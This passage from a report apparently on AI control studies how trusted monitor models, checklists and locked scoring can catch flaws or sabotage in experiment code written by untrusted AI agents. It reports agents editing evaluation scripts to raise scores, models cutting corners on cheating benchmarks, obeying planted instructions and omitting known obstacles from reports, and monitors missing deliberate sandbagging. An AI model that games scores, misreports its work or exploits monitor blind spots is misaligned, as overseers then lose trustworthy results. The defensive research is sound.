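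The human figure somewhat overstates human performance. Readers of the *TASTE* forum post pointed out that the researchers had discussed their answers while the models had not, and that each proposal got only about ten minutes of attention. Before discussion, the researchers agreed with one another at a rate close to chance. Choosing a promising proposal also takes different knowledge from finding a leak in a script.

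Another benchmark suggests that writing code and judging work are partly separate skills. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) compared 11 models' scores on a coding benchmark with their ability to choose between two ways of continuing a long task. GPT-5.5 ranked eighth at coding and second at choosing, while DeepSeek V4 Flash ranked fifth at coding and tenth at choosing. Better coders tended to choose better, but the 95% interval for the correlation runs from 0.04 to 0.89, so the link could be very weak or very strong. A group should therefore test a new model on experiments with known flaws before making it the monitor.

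### What "trusted" rests on

A model's weakness, age and clean audit are reasons to think that it isn't secretly working against its users, but they are weaker evidence that it does a job properly when nobody is checking.

Recent benchmarks measure that kind of everyday honesty, and the less capable models don't score better. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* covers CheatBench, a benchmark of shortcuts such as finding a hidden answer key. Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest cheating rate, at 11%. The next lowest was 39%, and Grok's was 78%. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes a similar tracker from the startup Gray Swan. Across 25 scenarios, GPT-6.2 Astra exploited loopholes 0.8% of the time and Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%. Several models with downloadable weights were among the worst.

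A weak model may therefore be bad at deceiving people and still be inclined to cut corners. As a monitor, it might skim a long script and return a plausible verdict without meaning any harm. A strong model, however, can't be classed as trusted just because it rarely cheats in tests, since it may recognise the tests and behave better than usual.

Good behaviour on one test also doesn't guarantee good behaviour on another. According to the system card quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, both GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller Sol were more likely than the earlier GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. That is a serious fault in a reviewer, whose job is to report problems.

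A monitor also has to ignore instructions in the material it reads, since the untrusted model wrote much of it. iAfrica reports that in Gray Swan's tests, attackers with up to 15 attempts got Gemini 4 Argon to follow planted instructions 2.3% of the time, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. A model that is so easy to redirect is a poor choice of monitor, even if it has no harmful aims of its own.

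All this evidence applies to one version of a model, so a retrained monitor needs a new audit. The untrusted model should have no access to the monitor's weights, its instructions or the program that records its verdicts.

### Blind spots that the monitor shares with the author

A trustworthy, skilled monitor can still miss a flaw because it learned the same mistake as the code's author. Both were probably trained on a lot of public code. Yang and colleagues' detector flagged leakage even in tutorials, and a model trained on many tutorials that fit word weights before splitting the data may treat this as normal practice.

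The risk is probably greater if the monitor and author are closely related. Companies often release a small, cheap model alongside a large one, and may train the small one on the large one's outputs. Such a model is weaker than the author but may have learned its habits. An older model avoids this particular problem because it was trained before the author existed.

MINT Lab's *Alignment and Control* (2026) describes an experiment by Fornasiere and colleagues that shows such a blind spot. They trained versions of a small language model to be fixated on Italian food or on military submarines. From these they built detectors, which use a model's internal activity to identify its behaviour. Detectors built from a model with one fixation consistently under-detected that fixation but could still detect the other. The models were tiny and the detectors did not review code, so the experiment shows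 only that a detector can inherit a specific blind spot.

### Whether several monitors beat one

A second monitor might catch some of the flaws that the first misses. Suppose each monitor flags 50% of flawed experiments and 10% of sound ones, and a person examines anything that either flags. If their errors are independent, the pair flags 75% of flawed experiments and 19% of sound ones. If they always make the same errors, the second monitor adds nothing. Two runs of the same model will usually be closer to this case than to independence.

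When Jha combined monitors that look for backdoors, the monitors' skill mattered more than whether they came from different model families, which might be expected to make their errors more independent. The gain from combining monitors also shrank as they got better. Two weak monitors may disagree often simply because both make many mistakes.

Kezendirane's results support adding a second monitor in one case but not in another. With the broad prompt, adding the 8B monitor to Gemini would have caught no further attempts, since Gemini had already flagged all four that the 8B monitor caught. On the unfamiliar trick, the 8B monitor with the narrow prompt would have caught all 25 attempts that Gemini missed, though its explanations were false. So a weaker second monitor can help when it misses different flaws, but people have to investigate its flags without relying on its explanations. With a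 limited budget, a group should usually find the best single monitor first and add another only if it catches flaws that the first one misses.

### When trust and skill pull apart

The main reason to insist on a trusted monitor is to catch deliberate flaws, and weak monitors have done this badly. In 2025, Anthropic's *Automated Researchers Can Subtly Sandbag* found that prompted monitors from the Claude 3 and 3.5 generations had low recall at false alarm rates that reviewers could tolerate. *CTRL-ALT-DECEIT Sabotage Evaluations for Automated AI R&D*, also from 2025, found that monitors were better at catching sabotaged code than deliberate underperformance, and that combining several monitors' predictions gave good results. Both the models that write code and the models that monitor it have become much more capable since then, so neither result gives a reliable figure for late 2026.

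A laboratory that chooses a weaker, trusted monitor can still use flags from stronger untrusted models, but it should give weight to an approval only if it comes from a trusted model. A person can check a flag, such as a report that line 40 leaks test messages, by reading that line. But when an untrusted model reports no problems, there is no specific claim to check, so the laboratory would have to rely on the model's honesty.

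Some invented numbers show what each reviewer contributes. Suppose that 95 of 100 flawed experiments contain honest errors and 5 contain sabotage. A strong untrusted reviewer flags 80% of the honest errors but none of the sabotage, because it shares the author's aims. A weaker trusted monitor flags 50% of the honest errors and 30% of the sabotage:

| Reviewer | Honest errors caught (of 95) | Sabotage caught (of 5) | Total |
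|---|---|---|---|
| Strong untrusted model | 76 | 0 | 76 |
| Weaker trusted monitor | 47.5 | 1.5 | 49 |
| Both, if their misses are independent | 85.5 | 1.5 | 87 |

If the laboratory judged by the total alone, it would use only the strong reviewer and catch no sabotage. The five sabotage cases may also matter more than their number suggests, since a saboteur can choose which experiments to spoil. Using both reviewers costs more, and the untrusted one could swamp people with pointless flags. The laboratory should therefore count how many of the untrusted reviewer's flags turn out to be right and examine the trusted monitor's flags separately.

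The group should first set a minimum level of skill for the trusted monitor, measured on known flaws in similar code. A monitor that flags 10% of experiments at random will catch about 10% of the flawed ones, however honest it is. Among the models that meet the minimum, the group can choose the one it has most reason to trust. If reviewers mostly expect honest mistakes, they can accept a newer model with a shorter record. An older model with a longer record is safer if the code's author has a strong reason to want a particular result, for example because the experiment tests a method for controlling models like the author.

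The minimum capability a monitor needs rises as authors improve and their experiments get more complicated. A monitor that could follow last year's scripts may not be able to follow this year's. The group can keep using it longer by requiring simpler code and a more detailed specification, or by giving it a narrower job, such as checking only how the data moves through the script. Once no trusted model can do even that, a person has to read the code before anyone relies on the result.

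## Framing the questions put to the monitor

The question a monitor has to answer affects how hard its job is. An *open* question, such as "Is this experiment sound?", requires the monitor to think of everything that could be wrong, look for each problem and weigh what it finds. The monitor can answer a *narrow* question, such as "Does the script compute word weights before it splits the data?", by reading a few lines of code. Narrow questions suit a weak monitor better, but a list of them covers only the flaws that somebody thought of, so a review needs both kinds.

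### Open questions and easy approval

Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SoundnessBench*, put an open question to 12 language models. They took 1,099 research proposals from papers submitted to ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, removed the results, and asked whether the planned experiments could properly test the hypothesis. The right answers came from the soundness scores that the conference's reviewers had given. The models answered once with a standard prompt and once with a strict one, which told them to call a proposal unsound unless it was clearly strong:

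| Prompt | Unsound proposals rejected (recall) | Sound proposals rejected (false alarm rate) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 26.0% | 8.2% |
| Strict | 80.1% | 63.8% |

With the standard prompt, the models approved 74.0% of the unsound proposals. The strict prompt mostly made them more likely to reject any proposal, sound or not. GPT-5.4, which had the best balance with the standard prompt, rejected every proposal with the strict one. Half of the models, including Claude Opus 4.6, did better overall with the strict prompt, and the other half did worse.

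The labels are imperfect because the conference reviewers had seen the results. But when researchers judged 327 of the proposals from the proposals alone, the models still approved 64.8% of those the researchers called unsound. GPT-5.4 did catch obvious flaws. Its approval rate on 100 sound proposals fell from 77.0% to 1.0% after Ho and colleagues inserted severe mismatches between hypothesis and experiment.

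The description of the work under review can change a monitor's verdict. The automated auditor in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* read programs that each carried out one step of a larger scientific problem. When the prompt opened with the whole problem, the auditor flagged 87.7% of the defective programs and 68.7% of the correct ones over eight readings. Some of its objections faulted a single step for not solving the whole problem. After the researcher rewrote the prompt to focus on the step, the auditor flagged 72.8% of the defective programs and 36.0% of the correct ones. The prompt therefore needs to specify exactly what the code under review is supposed to do.

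Neef, Jungnickel and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection*, compared open and narrow prompts for finding security flaws, rather than for reviewing research code. Six models searched four website add-ons, each with one known flaw. Prompts that named the type of flaw generally did better than open ones, though one model did best with an open prompt. Detailed step-by-step instructions made little difference. Naming the right type also gave the models a hint that a real reviewer could not give without asking about every type in turn. All six models missed the same flaw, whichever prompt they had.

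### Sixty-six questions for a small model

*scicode-lint* (Samsonau, 2026) describes a tool that splits the work between a strong model and a weak one. Claude Opus 4.6 used the documentation of the relevant software libraries to write 66 narrow questions about common errors in scientific code. Qwen3-8B, a small model that runs on a single workstation graphics card, answers all 66 for each file. The idea is that writing a good question takes much more skill than answering one.

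The question about scaling statistics, shortened and reworded here, has four parts:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| The concern | A mean, standard deviation, minimum or maximum computed from all the data carries test information into training |
| What to look for | Code that fits a scaler to the full data before the split, or joins the training and test data before taking a mean |
| What is not a bug | Values read from constants or a settings file; statistics from the training data alone, after the split; a step that a comment describes as intentional |
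| The answer | Yes if test samples contributed to the statistics, otherwise no |

The third part keeps the small model from flagging harmless code. For example, a script that divides every pixel value by 255 also scales its data before the split, but this leaks nothing about the test set because 255 is a constant. But the exclusion for comments makes sense only if the code's author is honest. A comment calling a step intentional is no evidence that the step is sound, so a group reviewing an untrusted model's code should remove this exclusion and excuse a step only if the specification allows it.

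Each question comes with at least three examples of faulty code and three of sound code for testing and revising its wording. One question, about results that vary between runs on a GPU, at first flagged all code that used a GPU. The revised version applies only to code that trains a model. Three rounds of revisions cut the tool's false findings on one set of published code from 408 to 45. Confirmed findings also fell, from 116 to 85, so the gain in precision probably came with some loss of recall.

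Samsonau reports 97.7% accuracy on the test files written for the questions. The table below also gives precision and recall for those files, taken from the tool's page on the Python package index (PyPI), *scicode-lint*.

| Code | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Short test files written for the questions | 97.7% | 97.0% |
| 50 AI-written scripts with 148 planted bugs | 58.0% | 85.1% |
| Public notebooks: preprocessing before the split | 65% | 100% |
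| Public notebooks: repeated use of test data | 80% | 18% |
| Public notebooks: overlap between training and test data | No detections | 0% |
| Published papers used to revise the questions | 62% | Unknown |
| Published papers kept back until the end | 54% | Unknown |

The most reliable figures come from the notebooks that Yang and colleagues labeled by hand. The tool found every case of preprocessing before the split, which often shows in two nearby lines. It found only 18% of the cases of repeated test data use, which is harder to see because the evaluations can be hundreds of lines apart. Overlap between training and test data, such as reworded test messages in the training set, is even harder to see because a reviewer has to know what the rows mean to recognise near-copies.

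The tool also did badly on the most serious problems in published code, such as data leakage and failing to clear old gradients. Only 5 of its 21 findings in this category (24%) were valid, compared with about 70% for less serious problems.

### Why precision falls on real code

Part of the drop from 97.7% to 62% occurs because precision falls when flaws are rarer, even if the monitor is just as accurate. Suppose that, on a given question, the monitor flags every flawed file and 1% of sound ones. If half the files have the flaw, as in a typical set of test examples, precision is 99%. If only one file in a hundred has it, precision is about 50%.

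Real code is closer to the second case. The first set of published papers supplied 119 files, so 66 questions per file gives 7,854 answers. Of the 137 answers that reported a bug, 52 were wrong or uncertain. Those 52 are less than 1% of all answers, but they amount to about four doubtful findings for every ten files.

The small model also missed more bugs, as the recall figures show. The test files are short and built around one problem, while in real scripts the same problem is harder to find among functions, unusual names and library features. The tool reads one file at a time, so it can't detect a data split made in another file. Samsonau found that fragments of code caused many false alarms, and kept only the 13% of files that contained a complete pipeline. A research group can't discard the rest of an experiment, so it should give the monitor all the files that a question depends on.

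The fall from 62% to 54% on new papers suggests that the revisions partly fitted the questions to the first set. Both figures also depend on the judgment of Claude Sonnet 4.6, which checked the findings in published code instead of a person. A larger monitor would probably improve all these results, but Samsonau tested only one. Letting the monitor reason before answering raised accuracy on the test files from about 78% to 98%.

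### Trusting questions written by a strong model

If a strong model writes the questions, the review partly depends on a model that the group may not trust. This is still much safer than letting the strong model review the code, because the model writes the questions once, before the experiment exists, and people can read every question and test it on code they already understand.

People should pay most attention to the exclusions, since one that is too broad will exclude real flaws. They should also look for missing questions, because testing the existing ones can't reveal them. It helps to start from the group's own list of flaws and let the model word the questions and suggest additions. The test examples should come from someone else, because a model that misunderstands a flaw will write a faulty question and matching faulty examples. A model should not write the questions for reviewing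 its own code.

Honest question-writers also leave things out. In *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), models judged 1,147 pairs of AI answers against lists of yes-or-no criteria. They were about 27 percentage points more accurate with lists written by people than with lists they wrote themselves. The models were good at checking explicit instructions but often failed to infer a task's unstated requirements. Many experimental flaws violate requirements of this kind.

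A question that works well with one model may not work well with another. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) reviews evidence that criteria written by different models vary widely, and warns against using one list with every model. The group should therefore test each question on the monitor that will answer it.

Once the list works, the group should finalize it before the review begins. In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a benchmark of unsolved biomedical questions, replacing free-form ratings with a fixed checklist raised the correlation between AI judges from 0.35 to 0.82. Judges who agree can still be wrong, but a fixed list at least makes the verdicts on different experiments comparable.

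### Choosing between two designs

Narrow questions work best when the evidence is in particular lines. Many flaws are instead in the experiment's design, such as a comparison that changes two things at once. Ebadian and colleagues tested how well models judge designs, using the 1,858 experiment plans from published papers. A language model had inserted flaws into these plans, which were each about 1,050 words long, and inserting the flaws typically changed 2% of the text. The model being tested saw the original and flawed versions side by side and had to choose the sounder one.

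Each model judged every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and got credit only if it chose the original both times. Guessing would score 25%. Claude Opus 5 scored 77.9%, while the older Opus 4.6 scored 43%, although about 66% of its individual choices were right. When a model was right in only one order, it was usually the order with the original first.

Most of these one-sided successes were not luck. A second model graded the reasoning behind Opus 4.6's correct choices in such pairs and classified 92.0% of them as identifying the inserted flaw and explaining why it mattered. Yet Opus 4.6 still picked the flawed design when the order was reversed. With one extra query per pair, a group can ask in both orders to expose these unstable verdicts, and have a person review any pair on which the answers disagree.

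Judging one design alone was harder than comparing two. The models scored each design from 0 to 100, three times, without seeing the other version, and an answer counted as correct if the original had the higher average. Opus 5 got 68.8% right. Guessing would score 50%, so the comparable figure from the paired test is the share of individual choices that were right, which was 86% to 88% for the two best models. Every model did worse when scoring designs singly, by 4 to 19 points. Giving the models fixed criteria written for each experiment did not remove the difference, so a checklist may help less with flaws in design than with flaws in code.

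Ebadian and colleagues then tried four kinds of help on 896 of the harder pairs, using Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro:

| Help given | Effect |
|---|---|
| Saying that one design contains a flaw | Both models improved |
| Also naming the category of flaw | The largest additional gain for both |
| Supplying separate critiques of each design, sorted by severity | Both improved, Opus 4.7 more |
| All of these together | Best result for Opus 4.7, but no further gain for Gemini beyond naming the category |

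A monitor reviewing a real experiment can't have the first two kinds of help, since nobody knows whether there is a flaw. The group could ask about each of the study's eight categories in turn, but most of those searches would look for a flaw that isn't there. Every pair in the study contained a flaw, so the results don't show how many false alarms such searches would cause. Separate critiques are easier to adopt because they don't require knowing about a flaw in advance. The monitor can list each design's problems by severity before comparing the designs.

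### When comparison misleads

Comparing answers has weaknesses too. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) had AI judges assess pairs of answers, then rewrote the losing answer to sound more confident, wordier or more flattering. The judges changed their preference in about 35% of cases when they compared the answers directly, but in only 9% when they scored each one separately. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small OpenAI models often gave a pair of answers nearly the same score but picked a winner when forced to choose, and the winner could change between attempts.

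These results fit with Ebadian's if comparison draws attention to whatever differs. The experiment plans differed almost only in the flaw, while the rewritten answers differed mainly in tone, which should not have mattered. The prompt should therefore ask a monitor with a reference version to list the differences between the two versions and say how each could change the result. If the prompt asks which version is better, the monitor may reward style.

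### How models talked themselves into flawed designs

When a model chose the flawed design, it had often noticed the relevant issue and dismissed it. Ebadian and colleagues found seven recurrent errors in the models' reasoning, one of which was mistaking detail for rigour. In one pair, the flawed design leaked some information about the right answers through image captions. The model called the leak minor and preferred this design because it disclosed the procedure, which the other design left unspecified.

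Another error was to treat common practice as proof of validity. One model favored a flawed design partly because it followed the usual approach in its field, though a usual approach can still be wrong for a particular claim. Models also repeated the justification included with a flawed design. This error is especially serious in a monitor because an untrusted model can write a plausible justification for any step.

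The other four errors were relying on a false memory of the published paper, applying a real principle in the wrong place, giving a decisive flaw no more weight than a minor one, and contradicting earlier reasoning. In one such contradiction, a model objected to a design that left failed cases out of a win rate, then praised the same exclusion after the order changed.

Asking the monitor how a suspicious step would change the reported number can guard against several of these errors at once, because the answer doesn't depend on whether the step is documented, common or well explained. For the classifier, the correct answer would be that reworded test messages in the training set raise the new method's accuracy without changing the baseline's.

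### Flaws that experts disputed

Because models inserted the flaws and ran most of the checks on them, Ebadian and colleagues asked people with graduate-level training in machine learning to review 210 pairs. Each reviewer first chose the sounder design without knowing which was the original, then saw the inserted flaw and judged whether it was real and important. The reviewers accepted 166 pairs, or 79%. The sample had a larger share of difficult pairs than the full benchmark, and correcting for this gives an estimated acceptance rate of 86% for the whole benchmark, with a 95% interval of 81% to 91%.

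In most of the rejected pairs, the reviewer agreed that the edit changed the experiment but didn't think it made it clearly worse. Either the new version was a reasonable alternative, or the choice depended on something the plan didn't state. Other edits made too little difference to matter, and in a few cases the explanation of the supposed flaw was wrong.

Some of the models' errors in this benchmark are therefore disputes about what counts as a flaw. Reviewers accepted only 66% of the pairs that the three strongest models in an earlier comparison had all missed, compared with 93% of the pairs that at least two of them had solved. When the reviewers first chose between the two designs blind, they picked the original in only 59% of pairs. This figure isn't a fair measure of human skill, because the sample favored hard pairs and the choice was mainly meant to make reviewers read both designs.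 Still, the result suggests that a monitor should be able to answer "this depends on something I can't see" and name what is missing.

### A procedure for the review

No study has tested a complete procedure, but the results above support the following one:

1. Ask the narrow questions first, each in a separate request with the specification and the relevant code. Samsonau placed the code before the question so that the system could process it once for all 66, and a file of nearly 1,000 lines took about two and a half minutes.
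2. Require an answer of yes, no or can't tell, and the lines that support it. A "no" needs evidence as much as a "yes". For the scaling question, that means the line that splits the data and the line that computes the statistics. "Can't tell" should name the missing file.
3. Then ask an open question, such as "What else could make the reported result misleading?" The monitor should return specific problems, each with a line number and its likely effect on the result, and not just an overall verdict.
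4. If a reference version exists, such as an earlier script from the same group or the official code for the baseline, ask for the differences and their effects.

The wording of the third step needs testing too. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, the auditor flagged 25 of 56 defective programs, up from 10, when its prompt included one more sentence telling it to look for what the visible tests did not cover. The added sentence probably also led it to flag more correct programs, though that increase could be chance.

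For the message classifier, the list of narrow questions might begin like this:

| Question | Sound code that it should not flag | Lines to cite |
|---|---|---|
| Do word weights or other statistics include test messages? | Changes to one message at a time, such as lowercasing | The split and the calculation |
| Can a training message be a copy or rewording of a test message? | Copies made only from training messages | The split and the script that made the copies |
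| Does any choice of setting or model version depend on test accuracy? | One final evaluation after all the choices | Every evaluation on the test set |
| Does anything remove test messages? | A filter that the specification requires | Each filter and the logged count |
| Do the methods get different numbers of training updates or settings searches? | A difference that the specification requires | Both training calls and the list of runs |
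| Can a reported number come from anything except an evaluation? | Sample values used only in unit tests | The code that writes the results table |

Questions of taste, such as whether the benchmarks are interesting enough, don't belong on this list. *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (2025) suggests that verdicts on subjective questions tend to stay unstable even with a checklist. The group should record the narrow answers separately from the open findings, because a monitor may be reliable on only one kind.

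### What a fixed list will miss

The monitor can answer a narrow question correctly and still miss a closely related flaw. If the classifier script rewords the messages before the split but then computes its word weights from the training messages alone, the correct answer to the scaling question is no. Only the second question in the table covers the reworded copies.

Other flaws fall outside all the questions put to the monitor. *Complexity and Scale in AI-Assisted Workflow Management* (2026) describes a software project in which AI reviewers checked code against written rules. One rule had no effect for weeks until the reviewers checked it. But the written rules covered only six of the nine defects the team recorded during development, so even a perfect check of the rules would have missed the other three. This was a single small project, and the proportion will differ elsewhere.

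A list of questions is most likely to miss flaws specific to one experiment. A general question about unequal training can catch the extra updates that come with the reworded messages. But it won't catch an advantage the new method gains because the rewording model also corrects mislabeled messages, unless someone thinks of that possibility for this experiment. The list can also miss library bugs and errors that arise only when two correct parts are combined.

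The open question is meant for these cases, though models answer it less reliably. When an answer to it or a person's review reveals a new kind of flaw, the group can write a narrow question about that flaw, with examples of sound and faulty code, and use it in later reviews. Every question adds some false alarms, so the group should also reword or drop any question that rarely leads to a real flaw and often flags sound code, unless the flaw is serious enough to justify the extra checking.

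## Adding checks that do not rely on the monitor's judgement

An ordinary program can find some flaws by comparing two files, counting rows or recomputing a number. It gives the same answer every time, and persuasive comments in the code don't affect it. If the group runs such checks first, it can focus the monitor on flaws that take judgement to recognise.

In the record-keeping study described earlier, Kezendirane also tested a check with only two rules. One rule flags an agent that removes a required order from its list before resolving it. The other flags an order marked complete without an entry that cites its own delivery records. The check caught all 14 manipulation attempts and flagged 1 of 35 honest failures, while the best model monitor caught at most 11 attempts. This comparison is biased towards the rules, because they are nearly identical to the definitions Kezendirane used to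 label the episodes. When the agent added unrequested orders, which neither rule covers, the check missed all 5 scripted episodes and all 25 in the replication.

### Keeping the scoring out of the agent's reach

An agent that can edit every file in its workspace can also edit the script that computes its score. In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) tested ways to prevent this on three machine-learning tasks: predicting credit risk, classifying small images and judging the sentiment of sentences. Each workspace contained the data, a training script and an evaluation script, and the agent proposed edits to raise the test score.

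The researchers collected three kinds of evidence. The first was a *hash* of the evaluation script, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the file. The second was a log of every file that the program opened, with test files marked. The third was a recomputed score, which came from a clean copy of the scoring code outside the workspace. They then compared four access regimes, using scripted agents that always tried both to alter the evaluation and to read the test data during training:

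| Regime | Code that sets the score | Training can read test data | Altering the evaluation | Reading the test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | The agent's copy | Yes | Succeeded | Succeeded |
| Locked scoring | The clean copy | Yes | Failed | Succeeded |
| Blocked test data | The agent's copy | No | Succeeded | Failed |
| Both defences | The clean copy | No | Failed | Failed |

Each defence alone left one route open, and combining them closed both. This was true in all 120 episodes per regime for each of two language models.

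Other agents were told only to improve the metric. They changed the evaluation code in half of the episodes, and the logs show no attempt to read test data during training. With locked scoring, none of their changes affected the score.

The 50% figure is a poor guide to how often research agents do this. The models were TinyLlama, with 1.1 billion parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen, both far weaker than the agents that laboratories now use. Atinafu and Cohen ran two types of agent equally often, and the rate was exactly 0.5 with both models. This may be because one type edited the evaluation code every time and the other never did, but the paper doesn't report the types separately. The paper also counted any edit to the evaluation script as an attempt, whatever its purpose.

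Much more capable models have tampered with scoring code too. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, which found the rates given earlier of 0% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) to 13.9% (DeepSeek-R1), includes tampering with evaluation functions among its shortcuts. Those rates cover several kinds of shortcut in different tasks, so they aren't comparable with the 50%. The US standards agency NIST cites METR's observation that models often raised their scores by modifying tests or scoring code in evaluations that included AI research tasks. NIST also reports that models' performance fell by about 15% when Scale AI blocked access to a website hosting many benchmarks.

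Locked scoring increased the agents' median running time by about 25 to 31%. Atinafu and Cohen attribute this to active agents triggering repeated evaluations, each of which needs a trusted recomputation. In control episodes where the agent changed nothing, using both defences added only about 2%. These episodes produced no false alarms, but they were an easy test because an honest agent doing real work may have a good reason to edit an evaluation script. In the open regime, the reported and recomputed scores differed in 11 of 240 control episodes. Atinafu and Cohen classified these as inconclusive because a mismatch alone doesn't show tampering.

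For the message classifier, the group could split the data itself, keep the 1,000 test messages, and run the trained model on them once the agent has finished. The scoring script can be very short:

```python
labels = read_private("test_labels.csv")    # outside the agent's workspace
preds = run_model(model, test_messages)     # one prediction per message ID
assert preds.keys() == labels.keys()        # all 1,000 messages and no others
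accuracy = sum(preds[i] == labels[i] for i in labels) / len(labels)
```

This rules out several of the flaws described earlier. The agent can't drop the long messages, remove unanswered questions from the denominator, choose settings by test accuracy or supply a placeholder score. The script is also easy to test on a few invented predictions whose correct accuracy is known. Careful testing is worthwhile because a bug would affect every experiment that uses the script.

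Yang and colleagues likewise recommend withholding test data, which they consider more robust than detecting leaks afterwards. Withholding only the labels isn't enough. In two competitions that gave participants the test data without labels, their detector flagged preprocessing leakage in about 56% of the notebooks, often because competitors had joined the training and test data before scaling them. The group running the agent also shouldn't report each test score back to it, because that would turn the test set into a second validation set. Some competitions give feedback on one part of the hidden data and use the rest for a single final score.

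Someone who understands the data still has to split it into training and test sets. If two messages come from the same conversation, a random split can put one in each set. Locked scoring would then compute the accuracy correctly, but on a test set that is too easy.

### Tracing data through the code

Static analysis examines code without running it. Yang and colleagues developed the method behind several later leakage detectors, which follows data from the point where the code loads it to the point where a model uses it:

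1. The detector classifies library operations by whether they handle rows separately, combine several rows or duplicate them. The researchers assigned these classes by hand, from the documentation of five widely used libraries.
2. It works out which datasets share rows. It treats the two sides of a split as independent unless an earlier step duplicated rows, because copies may then be on both sides.
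3. It finds where models train and make predictions by looking for calls such as `fit` and `predict`. If the code evaluates models on the same data repeatedly, the detector treats that data as a validation set. If it does so only once, the data counts as a test set.
4. It searches the resulting map for three patterns:

| Type of leakage | Pattern |
|---|---|
| Preprocessing | Training data contains a value computed from rows that include evaluation data |
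| Overlap | Training data shares rows with all of a model's evaluation data |
| Repeated use of test data | No model has a final evaluation on data used only once |

In the classifier script, `vectorizer.fit(all_messages)` combines rows, so the word weights contain information from every message. The script then uses those weights to transform the training messages. The detector can trace the weights from one step to the other and report a preprocessing leak even if the steps are far apart. In the public notebooks it flagged for this kind of leak, the steps were 293 lines apart on average.

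On the notebooks the researchers had checked by hand, 40 of the detector's 41 reports were correct (97.6% precision), and it found 40 of the 59 leaks (67.8% recall). The paper also gives an accuracy of 92.9%, which is less informative because a detector that never reported a leak would have been right on 79% of the 282 yes-or-no answers. Six of the 19 missed leaks involved libraries the detector didn't support.

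The detector reported 7 overlaps and 19 cases of repeated test use, compared with 8 and 32 in the hand-labeled sample. The small model in *scicode-lint* mostly missed these two kinds of leakage, so a static detector would catch some of the leakage a small monitor misses. The detector takes about three seconds per notebook.

Static analysis can't detect evaluations that the author ran and then deleted from the script. Someone would also have to specify what a group's own functions do, for example that `reword` makes near-copies of its input. Yang and colleagues point out that the tool is not a safeguard against deliberate cheating. A clean report is therefore weak evidence about code from an untrusted model.

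Later tools mainly make the method easier to use. *LeakageDetector* (AlOmar, DeMario and colleagues, 2025) presents a plugin for the PyCharm code editor that finds leaks and suggests repairs. *LeakageDetector 2.0* (2025) brings this to notebooks in VS Code, with quick fixes and advice from a language model. Some libraries offer pipelines, which fit each preprocessing step on the training data alone. But of the few notebooks in Yang's collection that used pipelines, 18.1% still had a preprocessing leak, often because the author had left some steps out of the pipeline.

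A check performed while the program runs can be more precise because it uses the actual rows. For example, the identifier check mentioned earlier can stop the program if a message and its reworded copy end up on opposite sides of the split. Yang and colleagues avoided such checks partly because public notebooks are slow or impossible to run. That matters less for an experiment the group has to run anyway.

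### Labels with a known ceiling

An experiment's correct result isn't known in advance, but a group can alter the data to limit how high an honest score can be. Luo and colleagues did this to test whether Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2 used test data in training. They flipped 20% or 30% of the labels in a two-class task without telling the systems. A model that had learned the true rule perfectly would disagree with every flipped label, so it would score 80% or 70%.

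The test set had 10,000 items, so the standard error of an accuracy near 80% is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 10,000), or 0.4 percentage points, and near 70% it is 0.46. A score of 82% would be about five standard errors above a ceiling of 80%, which is very unlikely to happen by chance.

Most of the 40 runs stayed at or below the ceiling. The table shows the seven runs mentioned earlier that had used a reduced or artificial dataset, in some cases without disclosing it:

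| System and run | Ceiling | Reported test accuracy | Excess in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist v2, run 7 | 80% | 100% | 50 |
| The AI Scientist v2, run 8 | 80% | 100% | 50 |
| The AI Scientist v2, run 11 | 70% | 97.48% | 60 |
| The AI Scientist v2, run 13 | 70% | 100% | 65 |
| The AI Scientist v2, run 3 | 80% | 80.30% | 0.8 |
| Agent Laboratory, run 16 | 70% | 71.00% | 2.2 |
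| Agent Laboratory, run 11 | 70% | 66.00% | None |

The standard errors assume the full 10,000 items and would be larger for a reduced test set. Neither system had trained on the test data, so the test caught a different flaw from the one it was designed to find. Four of the seven runs were far above the ceiling. Two were close enough to it that the difference could be mistaken for noise, and the last, which used an artificial dataset, was below it. Comparing each data file's hash with that of the original would be a more direct check, provided the log also shows which files the program used.

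In the classifier example, this method can detect a large leak but miss a smaller one. Suppose the group flips 20% of the validation and test labels before the agent receives the data. A classifier that is right on 88.1% of the messages should then score about 73%. If 800 test messages have near-copies in the training set, and the classifier repeats the labels on those copies, it will score about 95%, above the ceiling of 80%. With 190 near-copies, which could produce the whole reported gain, it will score only 78%, so the check will miss the leak.

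Comparing the gains may reveal the smaller leak. With 20% of the labels flipped, a real gain of 2.3 points should shrink to about 1.4, because correcting a mistake counts against the new method when the label is flipped. The gain from 190 near-copies would grow to about 5 points, because the classifier would also reproduce the flipped labels. These figures come from arithmetic, the method is untested, and the sampling error with 1,000 test messages is more than a point. The method also works only for leaks that involve labels. It would not detect word weights computed from all the messages, because those weights use no labels.

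### Rules learned from sound training runs

Other checks test the training process. The tool by Gwardys runs up to 18 checks on one batch of data before training starts, typically in about a second. One check confirms that the optimizer, the part of the program that adjusts the model, covers every parameter meant to change. Another checks that an untrained classifier's loss is close to the value for guessing, about 0.69 with two balanced classes. Such a test cannot catch most silent errors because they occur elsewhere or later, as the earlier results from real bugs showed.

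*Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) presents TrainCheck, which continues checking during training. It learns its rules from programs believed to be sound, such as official examples. It records their library calls and changes to the model's state, generates candidate rules from templates, tests them against the records, and works out when each rule applies. During a new training run, it records only what it needs to check the rules, and it reports any violation.

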